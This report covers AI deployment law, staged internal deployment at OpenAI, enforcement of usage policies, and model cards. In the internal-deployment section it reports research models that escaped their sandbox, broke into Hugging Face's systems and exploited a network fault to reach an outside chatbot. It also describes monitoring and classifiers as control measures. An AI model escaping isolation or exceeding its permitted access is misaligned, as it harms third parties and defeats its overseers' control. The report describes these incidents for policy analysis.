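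The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats parts of SB 53 almost word for word, including its statement of purpose and the start of its definition of an "affiliate". If New York treats deployment as California does, a release like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would probably require a report there from January. The state's rulemaking power might also help, because a regulator could say, without waiting for a lawsuit, whether a public preview counts as evaluation.

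The EU's AI Act uses the language of product law. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which Article 3 defines as making it available in the EU for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. One covers models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

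Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been hard to fit under either exemption, assuming that people in the EU could use it. Google was not offering the model solely for scientific research, since anyone could use it to write software or plan a holiday. Even if Google called the experimental stage pre-launch testing, that exemption does not cover real-world testing, and the public was already using the model. Google supplied the model as part of its business, so it does not matter whether it charged. The most natural reading is that Google placed Gemini 2.5 Pro on the market on the first day of the experimental release. The same reasoning would apply to ChatGPT's free research preview.

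The "sole purpose" wording in the EU's research exemption is stricter than California's "primary purpose". Under SB 53, a company that wants both feedback and customers can argue about which mattered more, but any commercial purpose rules out the EU exemption. Still, the EU's rules might not have produced a public model card any sooner. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and much of the documentation they require goes to regulators and downstream developers instead of the public.

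Under all of these laws, a developer can give a model to a small group of outside testers without triggering the main duties, provided the purpose is really testing. A developer would find it much harder to justify calling a release to millions of people an experiment.

### Use by the developer's own staff

The labels and the legal definitions both concern people outside the company, but employees of an AI developer often use a new model in their daily work before anyone else can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats this internal use as a separate stage between research and public release. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI says it may stop training or decide against a release.

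The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) describes the safeguards at each stage, including alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and classifiers (programs that detect and stop dangerous requests or actions). The last column of the table applies California's definition to each stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards | Deployment under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
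| Research | Training, testing and use in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring | No |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work outside that environment | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | No, though other duties apply |
| External deployment | OpenAI offers it widely to people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | Yes |

Staff use does not fit the old idea of research. In the research stage, a model works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. When employees use the model for their jobs, it leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. If the model makes a mistake or deliberately breaks the rules there, it can directly affect how OpenAI builds and runs its products. The company calls moving a model from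 the sandbox to staff use a major change in risk.

OpenAI's internal use of a model is not deployment in the usual sense, because employees are not customers and no third party receives the model. A model card that warns the public about unsuitable uses comes too late for employees. An acceptable use policy is written for strangers who might misuse a model, whereas OpenAI knows who its employees are and can dismiss them. The main danger at this stage is that the model does something nobody asked for, such as sending confidential data to an outside address.

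OpenAI therefore tests models before they leave the sandbox. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions. In others, OpenAI replays records of past work from Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved. Once employees have the model, OpenAI monitors everything the model does and applies the same classifiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. By default, employees who use Codex must also run a tool that checks for risky actions and refers those actions back to the user.

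Two incidents in 2026 showed that an unreleased model can cause trouble outside the company developing it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. On 20 September, another research model exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. Both models were in the research stage, where their access was supposed to be narrowest, whereas a model used by staff has far more access from the start.

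OpenAI's earlier rules were tied more closely to deployment. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* said that the company would not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It also required safeguards during development, regardless of deployment plans, but only at the next level, "Critical". The protection offered by the rule for "High" models depended on whether "deploy" included use by staff. The 2026 review calls staff use "internal deployment" and sets conditions for it.

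California's legislature had already addressed part of the problem. Under state law, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it reviews risks before it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so the public does not learn from them which unreleased models a company is using. Most kinds of incident that a developer must report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

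OpenAI conducts its own stage reviews. An internal safety group may examine the decisions and a board committee oversees them, but outside testing happens mainly before public release, and only for the most capable models. OpenAI could also change the review procedure. The procedure would be harder to ignore if the company included it in the framework it publishes under SB 53, because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and provides for civil penalties if they don't.

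## 2023 to 2026: how providers enforce usage policies on hosted models

In November 2022, OpenAI stopped reviewing products before launch, so it had to look for violations among people already using its models. A company that hosts its model is well placed to do this because every request passes through its computers. Still, in 2023 and again in 2026, journalists got ChatGPT to write campaign messages that OpenAI forbids.

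### From a rule to a closed account

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends text to its model Claude, including people who reach it through another firm's app. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, and OpenAI's current rules followed eight days later. Some of the rules are very short. OpenAI, for instance, forbids "academic dishonesty" without defining it, so it has to decide what the phrase covers before software can look for it.

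OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the software the company uses to enforce its policies. Classifiers and reasoning models are used to identify what a text is about, and blocklists catch particular items. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known illegal images. OpenAI also acts on reports from users. It says staff "may" review flagged content, so software could act without human review.

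Anthropic described a similar process in an early, undated page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*. The company tracked each customer's violations, and passing a threshold triggered an automatic response or a review. Staff decided borderline cases and regularly checked whether the classifiers were sorting content correctly.

The mildest response is to block a single answer. Anthropic says a block doesn't necessarily mean the user has broken a rule, since some of its filters cover subjects with legitimate uses. It can also send a warning. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on the amount of violating traffic across the whole account, so a business may get one because of what its own customers type. After that, Anthropic can slow an account down, suspend it or close it. OpenAI considers how serious the violation is and whether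 the user has broken its rules before. In its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, OpenAI gave uploading child sexual abuse material as an example of a violation that leads it to close an account.

Some violations become visible only when several accounts are viewed together. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. Its members also asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text and reformat data for spreadsheets, requests that would look harmless on their own.

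A banned Anthropic user can log in to the closed account and fill in an appeal form, though the company warns that replies are taking longer than normal. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service. In Britain it aims to finish them within 10 business days, according to its *UK Online Safety Act* page, and a firm's product may not work during that time.

### What the ban figures leave out

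Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The latest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Earlier totals are in its *Platform Security* (2025) and in the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces the appeal figures for late 2025 on its page *Public Data. Public Sources*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
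|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the company doesn't explain why on its page. It bans people for harmful use, but also for breaching its terms of service or opening an account in a country it doesn't serve. One person who opens 50 accounts to get round a ban can add 50 to the total.

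Readers can learn little from the figures about what share of violations Anthropic catches, because nobody outside the company knows how many occur. Assuming all 11.4 million bans were correct, Anthropic caught 95% of the accounts that broke the rules in those six months if there were 12 million of them, but 11% if there were 100 million. The number of bans would rise if Anthropic gained users, tightened its rules, improved its software or made more mistakes.

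A provider could estimate the share of violations its software misses by having people read a random sample of conversations, including ones the software had passed. This would intrude on some customers' privacy. Outsiders could instead submit requests that plainly break a rule and see what happens, as journalists have done on a small scale. Neither Anthropic's transparency page nor OpenAI's gives such an estimate.

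Appeals are a poor guide to how many accounts a provider bans by mistake. The number of bans Anthropic overturned in early 2026 was about 11% of the number of appeals it received, compared with 3% in the previous six months. But only about one ban in 29 was appealed. If the bans that were not appealed were wrong just as often, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, it made 42,000. The true number is probably between the two, because spammers with throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal and some honest users may not bother.

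Anthropic's child-safety figures suggest that detection depends heavily on the type of violation. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known images. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar conduct, which software has to recognise from what people write. The low number could mean that such conduct is rare on Claude or that Anthropic is missing most of it.

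OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports to the same centre for those six months but no total for bans or appeals. The company also publishes data on its moderation in the EU, but readers can't use it to work out how many accounts were closed. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions and that the data count warnings as suspensions.

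Enforcement also depends on the provider acting on what it can see. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Grok, which xAI hosts, made at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children in the weeks after 25 December 2025. xAI had said it would suspend people who did this. The researchers thought users, rather than xAI's own systems, had raised the alarm.

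### The ban on political campaigning

In March 2023 OpenAI banned the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying. The ban covered producing high volumes of campaign material and tailoring it to particular demographic groups. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, recorded the wording that June. There was an exception for grassroots advocacy groups, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*.

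OpenAI soon applied the ban to FiscalNote, whose VoterVoice service helps Washington interest groups send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. FiscalNote had promoted a way of using ChatGPT in this work. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reported that OpenAI was also building a classifier to flag requests for large amounts of campaign text. Such a classifier could miss a campaign worker who asks for one message and sends it to 100,000 people.

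The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for political messages aimed at specific groups of voters (*AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads*, 2023). ChatGPT wrote a message telling suburban women that Donald Trump's policies would bring economic growth and a safe environment for their families. For young city dwellers, it listed 10 of Joe Biden's policies. OpenAI told the newspaper in June 2023 that these messages broke its rules and that it was working on better detection, but ChatGPT still wrote them more than two months later.

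OpenAI revised its policies again in January 2024, before the presidential primaries. Jenna McLaughlin, a cybersecurity correspondent at NPR (2024), said the company could presumably refuse someone who signed up with a campaign email address but would struggle to prove who was using the chatbot, especially in local races. The Mozilla Foundation, which advocates for an open internet, then tested the ban with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription and produced personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes.

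OpenAI enforced the ban much faster against Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The start-up Delphi had built it for We Deserve Better, a super PAC that supported Phillips, and voters could talk to it on a public website. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account in January, after the bot had been up for a few days, according to GZERO Media's *AI has entered the race to primary Joe Biden*. Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* quotes OpenAI as saying the developer was "knowingly violating" its bans on campaigning and on impersonating people without consent.

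OpenAI suspended the developer of the Dean Phillips voice bot even though the bot told voters that it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips. One founder of the committee behind the bot, Matt Krisiloff, had also been chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, as Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) reported. The bot was a public product with a candidate's name on it, so it was far easier to find than a message that someone writes in ChatGPT and pastes into an email. OpenAI thus stopped an openly labelled chatbot while ChatGPT wrote unlabelled advertisements for anyone who asked. The committee reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, and OpenAI could not have prevented that.

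By the 2026 midterm elections, campaigns were using ChatGPT fairly openly. The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Paying for one does not break OpenAI's usage policies, and political consultants mostly use AI for internal work. Two of the candidates, however, stated in their filings that they had used it for advertising, which the policies forbid. The filings were public, so OpenAI could have found them without reading any conversations.

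The newspaper also repeated its tests, as quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, but around the start of September it refused the same request. It also wrote an email asking for donations to a particular candidate, then refused to write it later that day. OpenAI may have adjusted its safeguards over the summer, but that would hardly explain the same-day reversal. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model trained to refuse a request does not always do so, and a user who is refused can ask again.

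Eric Wilson, a Republican consultant, complained that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post about it. ChatGPT would have difficulty enforcing that distinction because a student and a campaign manager can type identical requests. In October, OpenAI set up a team to watch for violations of its terms during the midterm elections (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*).

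Anthropic chose a narrower rule in 2025, when it replaced a blanket ban on political content with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, as Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported. Its current policy forbids content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, so it might have allowed a bot as open about itself as Dean.Bot. The rule allows ordinary campaign work, but Anthropic often cannot check whether people comply, because it can see the message Claude writes but not the name under which a campaign sends it.

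### Medical advice and health products

OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. ChatGPT continued to answer medical questions, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* explained, although many users had concluded that it would stop. They had some reason to be confused, since ChatGPT itself gives people advice about their own symptoms. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treats such clauses as a way for AI companies to shift liability to their users.

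Since 20 November 2026 OpenAI has instead prohibited "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional's involvement. A patient who asks ChatGPT about a rash is now clearly outside the rule. A firm that builds a chatbot for patients is still covered, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a doctor must approve each answer or may just supervise the service.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, saying that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Yet in its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, the company says it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. Under the same terms, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for organisations, must check what it tells them and rely on their own professional judgement, and must not use it to analyse medical images or heart traces.

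Davidson and colleagues found the clause on diagnosis "somewhat at odds" with ChatGPT Health. A person who describes a symptom and asks what it means wants something very close to a diagnosis, even if a lawyer could argue that the product only provides information and leaves diagnosis to doctors. OpenAI can hardly call this use unexpected, because it advertises how many people ask such questions.

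In May 2024, Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* classed products that affect healthcare decisions as high-risk and imposed extra requirements on them, including human oversight. In August 2025, its *Usage policy update* limited those requirements to output that reaches consumers, leaving out dealings between businesses. In January 2026, the company launched Claude for Healthcare, which connects to clinical databases and helps with tasks such as coordinating care and deciding in advance whether an insurer will pay for a treatment.

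Anthropic's policy of November 2026 is much more precise than OpenAI's. A qualified person must review a diagnosis, a recommended dose or an interpretation of someone's symptoms before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. That individual must also be told that AI was involved. General information about how a treatment works and explanations of a diagnosis a doctor has already made need no review. An insurer can let Claude approve care that a clinician has ordered, but a person must review any refusal. This seems sensible, because a wrong refusal may leave a patient untreated, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

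A clinic's chatbot built on Claude could therefore explain what an antibiotic does. If the patient then asked whether the antibiotic had caused her rash, a nurse or doctor would have to check the answer before she saw it. Patients will move from one kind of question to the other without noticing, so the firm running the chatbot would have to detect the change and hold the reply. Anthropic would see both questions on its servers but not whether anyone at the clinic had read the answer first, so it would have to ask the firm or wait for a complaint.

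Some models add a disclaimer to their medical answers. Davidson and colleagues note that it is not yet known whether disclaimers deter users. Disclaimers probably don't deter many people from using a product that its maker promotes for health questions.

### What the rules cost researchers

Davidson and colleagues compared the November 2025 terms of five providers, sorting the rules into 15 categories such as weapons, child safety and misinformation. They then looked for rules that could restrict legitimate research.

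| Provider | Categories covered | What remains unclear for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | Whether they may infer emotions from text, or deceive volunteers in an experiment |
| OpenAI | 13 | Whether security studies count as intelligence work, and whether a personality study is forbidden profiling |
| Google | 10 | Which of several overlapping documents applies, and whether an experiment may use invented personas |
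| DeepSeek | 8 | How far short, general rules extend, including one against impersonating people |
| xAI | 7 | Whether they may do things the terms don't mention |

Longer terms give researchers more guidance but also more rules that their studies might break. Psychologists often mislead volunteers about the purpose of an experiment and explain it afterwards. A study of whether people can tell a chatbot from a person may need the chatbot to pose as a person. Anthropic prohibits convincing people that they are dealing with a human when they are not. Its current policy makes exceptions for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but not for experiments.

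OpenAI requires users to get its approval for national security and intelligence uses. A university group that studies online signs of terrorism might need this approval, particularly if a defence ministry funds the work, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. OpenAI also forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which a good deal of social science does.

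The researchers studied the wording of the terms and did not interview anyone affected, so it is unclear how many projects these rules have stopped. Providers may well tolerate most of these projects. A cautious ethics board could still reject one, and if a provider closes a team's account halfway through a study, the team may lose access to the model it was measuring.

Providers can remove some of the uncertainty about research uses by stating exceptions in their policies. Anthropic's current policy says that its section on surveillance, which includes the rule on inferring emotions, does not prohibit aggregated or anonymised analysis for other purposes, so a study of the general mood in thousands of posts now seems fairly likely to be allowed. OpenAI's policy expressly permits research, evaluation and benchmarking, but only in the section on training competing models, so the permission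 may not override prohibitions elsewhere.

Testing a model's safeguards is harder to accommodate, because the tester has to attempt what the policy forbids. In a 2024 open letter, researchers asked companies for a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against people who evaluate their models in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. They also asked for independent reviewers to consider researchers' applications for access, so that researchers who followed the rules would keep their accounts and companies could not choose who evaluated them. This second request may matter more for hosted models, since providers routinely close accounts but rarely sue.

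As of November 2026, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy included a general safe harbour. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", as it did in its 2025 policy. Anthropic permits security research on other people's systems with the owners' consent, but requires its own prior authorisation for attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards. Both companies prefer to approve particular users. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which it can loosen some of its filters, and OpenAI makes exceptions for specific partners. Approved researchers may get better access than the letter asked for, but they are chosen by the company they are examining.

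Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to providers' terms, which would allow genuine research on sensitive subjects under ethical oversight. It would resemble existing academic licences for commercial software. University ethics boards could provide the oversight for academic researchers, but journalists generally have no such board. In 2026, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for forbidden campaign messages to see whether it would refuse. This was arguably unsolicited safety testing, but OpenAI's policy has no exception for the press.

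## 2024 to 2026: what model cards say about intended use

OpenAI can close the account of a firm that breaks its rule on medical advice. A developer that publishes weights can't enforce its limits this way, and if it also chooses a permissive licence, the model card may be the only place those limits appear. By 2026 almost every widely downloaded model had a card. The "intended use" sections range from sales copy to outright prohibitions, and hardly anyone has studied whether the firms building on a model act on them.

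### The 2019 proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues set out the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to faults found only after companies had put models to use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems did not detect her face, and the documentation of such systems gave buyers little warning. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections.

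In the section on intended use, the developer describes the model's main uses, main users and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the out-of-scope part on warning labels for food and toys. They asked developers to consider what people might mistake the model for and, where possible, recommend a more suitable model. One of their examples, which any engineer can check, is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

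"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. The first is for a smile detector intended for fun applications, such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs. It lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only how faces looked. The second is for software that scores comments for toxicity. Its intended uses include helping human moderators, but exclude "fully automated moderation" and judgements about particular individuals.

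Mitchell and colleagues imagined several kinds of reader, including software developers choosing a model, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, and policymakers. They also hoped that people harmed by a model might use its card "to pursue remedies". In their template, they ask whether the model will inform decisions on "matters central to human life", a phrase Meta later used in LLaMA's card. They acknowledged that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards.

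### Intended use in 2026

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), which has a language model write the card, still uses the headings primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. These headings suit a single-purpose model, such as a smile detector, better than a general-purpose language model, whose developer would struggle to list every out-of-scope use.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 cover hosted models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* and Google's card for Gemma 4 cover open-weight models. NVIDIA summarises the Gemma 4 card on its site.

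| Model | Access | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Hosted | "General-purpose, production-ready agents", software engineering, complex knowledge work |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Hosted | "General use" |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Open-weight | Long coding projects, knowledge work and reasoning |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Open-weight | A "broad" range of uses, including content creation |

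In most intended-use statements, companies recommend the model rather than limit its use. Google considers Gemini 3.8 Flash well suited to a broad audience of "users, developers, and enterprises". On its page for Kimi K3, NVIDIA calls the model "ready for commercial or non-commercial use" rather than restricting it to research.

When developers limit use, they write warnings, conditions or prohibitions. A warning describes a fault. Google warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash may have the general limitations of language models, "such as hallucinations" (statements the model makes up). That applies to all of them, so the warning doesn't help anyone choose one. The same card later gives a more useful warning that the model did 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor on an automated safety test in several languages. Google's staff reviewed the losses on its safety tests and judged nearly all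 of them to be false alarms or not serious, but a clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients could still use the result to decide what to test first.

Some model cards allow a use only after the deployer has met a condition, usually testing. The cards for GPT-2 and LLaMA set such conditions, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) does not. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI* page comes closer, telling customers that their particular use might have further limitations to consider and that they remain responsible for following Google's policies. *Building Trust* (2024) criticizes intended-use sections for describing who should use a model and for what, but not how. It proposes that they also state which problems the developer will not fix, such as a model having "no protections" against prompt injection (text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions).

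In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google writes that the model "should not be integrated into certain systems", including those that engage in illegal activities or misinformation, and refers to its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. In the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash card, Google refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* for acceptable usage, and from there to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and finally the Gemini 3 Pro card. Readers therefore have to go through six cards to reach the policy, which is a seventh document. Google could easily shorten this process by naming the policy directly, as it does in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a video generator.

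Anthropic's card covers a single model released in two forms that differ in their safeguards. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the form for general use, while Mythos 5 is not designed to be "safe for general use", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In its card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says its classifiers will continue to block "some benign or borderline uses" as a precaution.

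The June card runs to 319 pages, and few customers can have read all of it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, on the forum LessWrong, a reviewer who goes through each new system card reports skipping parts. Much of such a document is for people who study the risks of AI. Mitchell and colleagues had in mind an engineer who reads a page or two before choosing a model, and that engineer needs a different, shorter document.

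### What the audits counted

Leading companies publish only a tiny fraction of all model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. It found cards for 32,111 models (about 43%), which accounted for 90.5% of downloads. It then used keywords to detect which standard sections each developer had filled in.

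| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly wrote about how they had made the model. Of the "Uses" sections they filled in, 58.2% described what the model was built to do and only 8.1% discussed misuse or out-of-scope use. A user study at Hugging Face had found that "Uses" and "Limitations" were the hardest sections to write. Developers also neglected the environmental section, but tools for building models had generated about 85% of those statements automatically. Such tools can estimate a model's emissions but not identify the uses that worry its developer.

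Some developers put disclaimers under "Limitations", such as "not intended for production" or a warning against clinical diagnosis. These appeared in 11.6% of the completed "Limitations" sections, or about 2% of all cards. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, the equivalent figure was about 35%.

Coverage has improved since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted almost 1.25 million cards on Hugging Face and found that 67% of models had one. Half of the cards were shorter than about 238 words, and the shortest was 11 characters. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 cards by hand or machine against a list of topics. Roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses, compared with more than 90% for technical matters such as the model's architecture. The 60% figure is far above Liang and colleagues' 8.1%, but they counted a theme within one section across thousands of mostly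 obscure models, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

In their survey of the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues also found what they call safety-specific fields in 376 cards, or 75.2%. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its developer wrote about safety. The identity of the developer mattered much more. Meta and Google used many safety-related words, while Alibaba used few in its Qwen cards.

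The apparent conflict with Liang and colleagues, who found fuller cards among the most popular models, may come from a difference in what was compared. Liang and colleagues compared the top 100 models with everything on the site, whereas Chae and colleagues compared 500 very popular models with one another. Developers with an audience may write longer cards than hobbyists do, without writing more as their downloads grow from one million to ten million.

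The keyword counts are also a poor measure of quality. Chae and colleagues used a broad list of words based on a risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Their two most frequent topics were information security, in 288 cards, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in 256. The word "capabilities" is on the list for both, so a card that praised a model's "coding capabilities" would count towards both topics even if it mentioned no risks. The list for environmental impact includes "environment", which programmers use for the software setup a model runs in. Even a passage that does discuss safety may be of little use. Chae and colleagues criticize vague disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", that don't explain what the developer tested.

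### Whether anyone reads them

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of adding a model card. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A member of the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded them in two batches in November 2022 and compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

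In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, while those of the comparison models did not change significantly. With so few models, the true increase could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why the batches differed. A card may well attract users, but an increase in only one of two batches is weak evidence that it does.

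Downloads are also a poor measure of whether people heed a warning. The count would be lower if a clinic decided against using a model because of its card, and higher if the card attracted a firm that ignored the section on out-of-scope uses.

Other experiments have studied the people who write documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) tested ways of nudging developers to write better cards. In *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems* (2020), people who had built AI models rated existing documents and wrote a section about a model of their own. They saw only extracts because the full documents were 5 to 13 printed pages long. Neither study followed a firm from reading a card to deciding whether to deploy the model.

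The evidence that cards change such decisions is therefore thin. Mitchell and colleagues left research on how readers interpret and use cards to future work. Five years later, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) asked why cards had not met their main goal, and in 2026 Chae and colleagues still listed the effect of cards on misuse as an open question. They suggest following models with good and bad documentation over several years and running controlled experiments on developers. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give engineers a product to build and a choice of models, vary the warning on one model's card, and see whether that changes how many engineers pick the model.

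### Advice and evidence

A model card is only advisory on its own, because it is not a contract. The prohibitions in the Gemini 3 Pro card bind Google's customers through the terms of service, and would do so even if the card omitted them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026), a file separate from the card, grants permission to use Kimi K3, and a customer who tries the model on NVIDIA's site must also read two NVIDIA agreements.

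Defenders of model cards can accept all of this, because they expect a card to help people who want to use a model properly. A specific warning can do that and takes very little effort to write. The sample card for the toxicity software showed that its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that a later version did much better. A newspaper that read this would know to avoid the first version, even without the threat of a lawsuit.

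A card is also a dated public record of what the developer knew. A hospital's buyers can ask a supplier why it chose a model whose card rules out clinical use. A patient harmed by a chatbot could cite the card as evidence that the firm that deployed it had been warned, though the patient would still need a legal claim against that firm. The developer could cite the same disclaimer in its own defence, which gives it a reason to write disclaimers that cover almost anything.

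Regulators have begun to rely on such records too. The EU's standard form for the documentation required by its AI Act covers intended use and restrictions. Models under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt from this requirement if the developer also publishes information on their architecture and use, which Chae and colleagues note a model card can often provide. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so its law does not cover most open-weight models, and buyers of many of these still get only a voluntary model card.

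### A safety card for open-weight models

Chae and colleagues want developers to publish a separate safety card with open-weight models. Their template has nine sections and replaces much of the free text with checkboxes and fill-in blanks. It keeps the old headings for intended and out-of-scope uses and adds a list of assumptions about deployment, for example that others will fine-tune the model and that nobody will monitor them.

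Its main addition is a section on heritage, where the developer names the models it started from and any others that shaped the result, for instance by writing training examples or judging answers. A model can acquire another's behaviour this way, including when to refuse a request, and a firm that builds on it has no way of knowing. Another section covers how the developer made the model safe and whether people or another AI system supplied the feedback.

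The developer also reports how the model behaved when testers tried to misuse it, whether directly, through role play or over several turns of conversation. For medical content, the developer states whether the model avoids giving a diagnosis without a disclaimer, whether it refers people to professionals, and whether anyone tested it on harmful medical scenarios. An engineer at the booking-software firm would learn much more from a "no" to the last question than from "research use only", because the engineer would know that the firm had to do that testing itself. The template states that the results apply only to the version tested, so the firm would have to repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

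At the end, the developer states whether the safety card, the usage policy and the licence agree, and explains any conflict. Alibaba, for example, would have to explain why it published Qwen under a licence that permits uses its usage policy forbids. Chae and colleagues would remove the conflict by rewriting Apache 2.0 for models and making the usage policy part of the licence.

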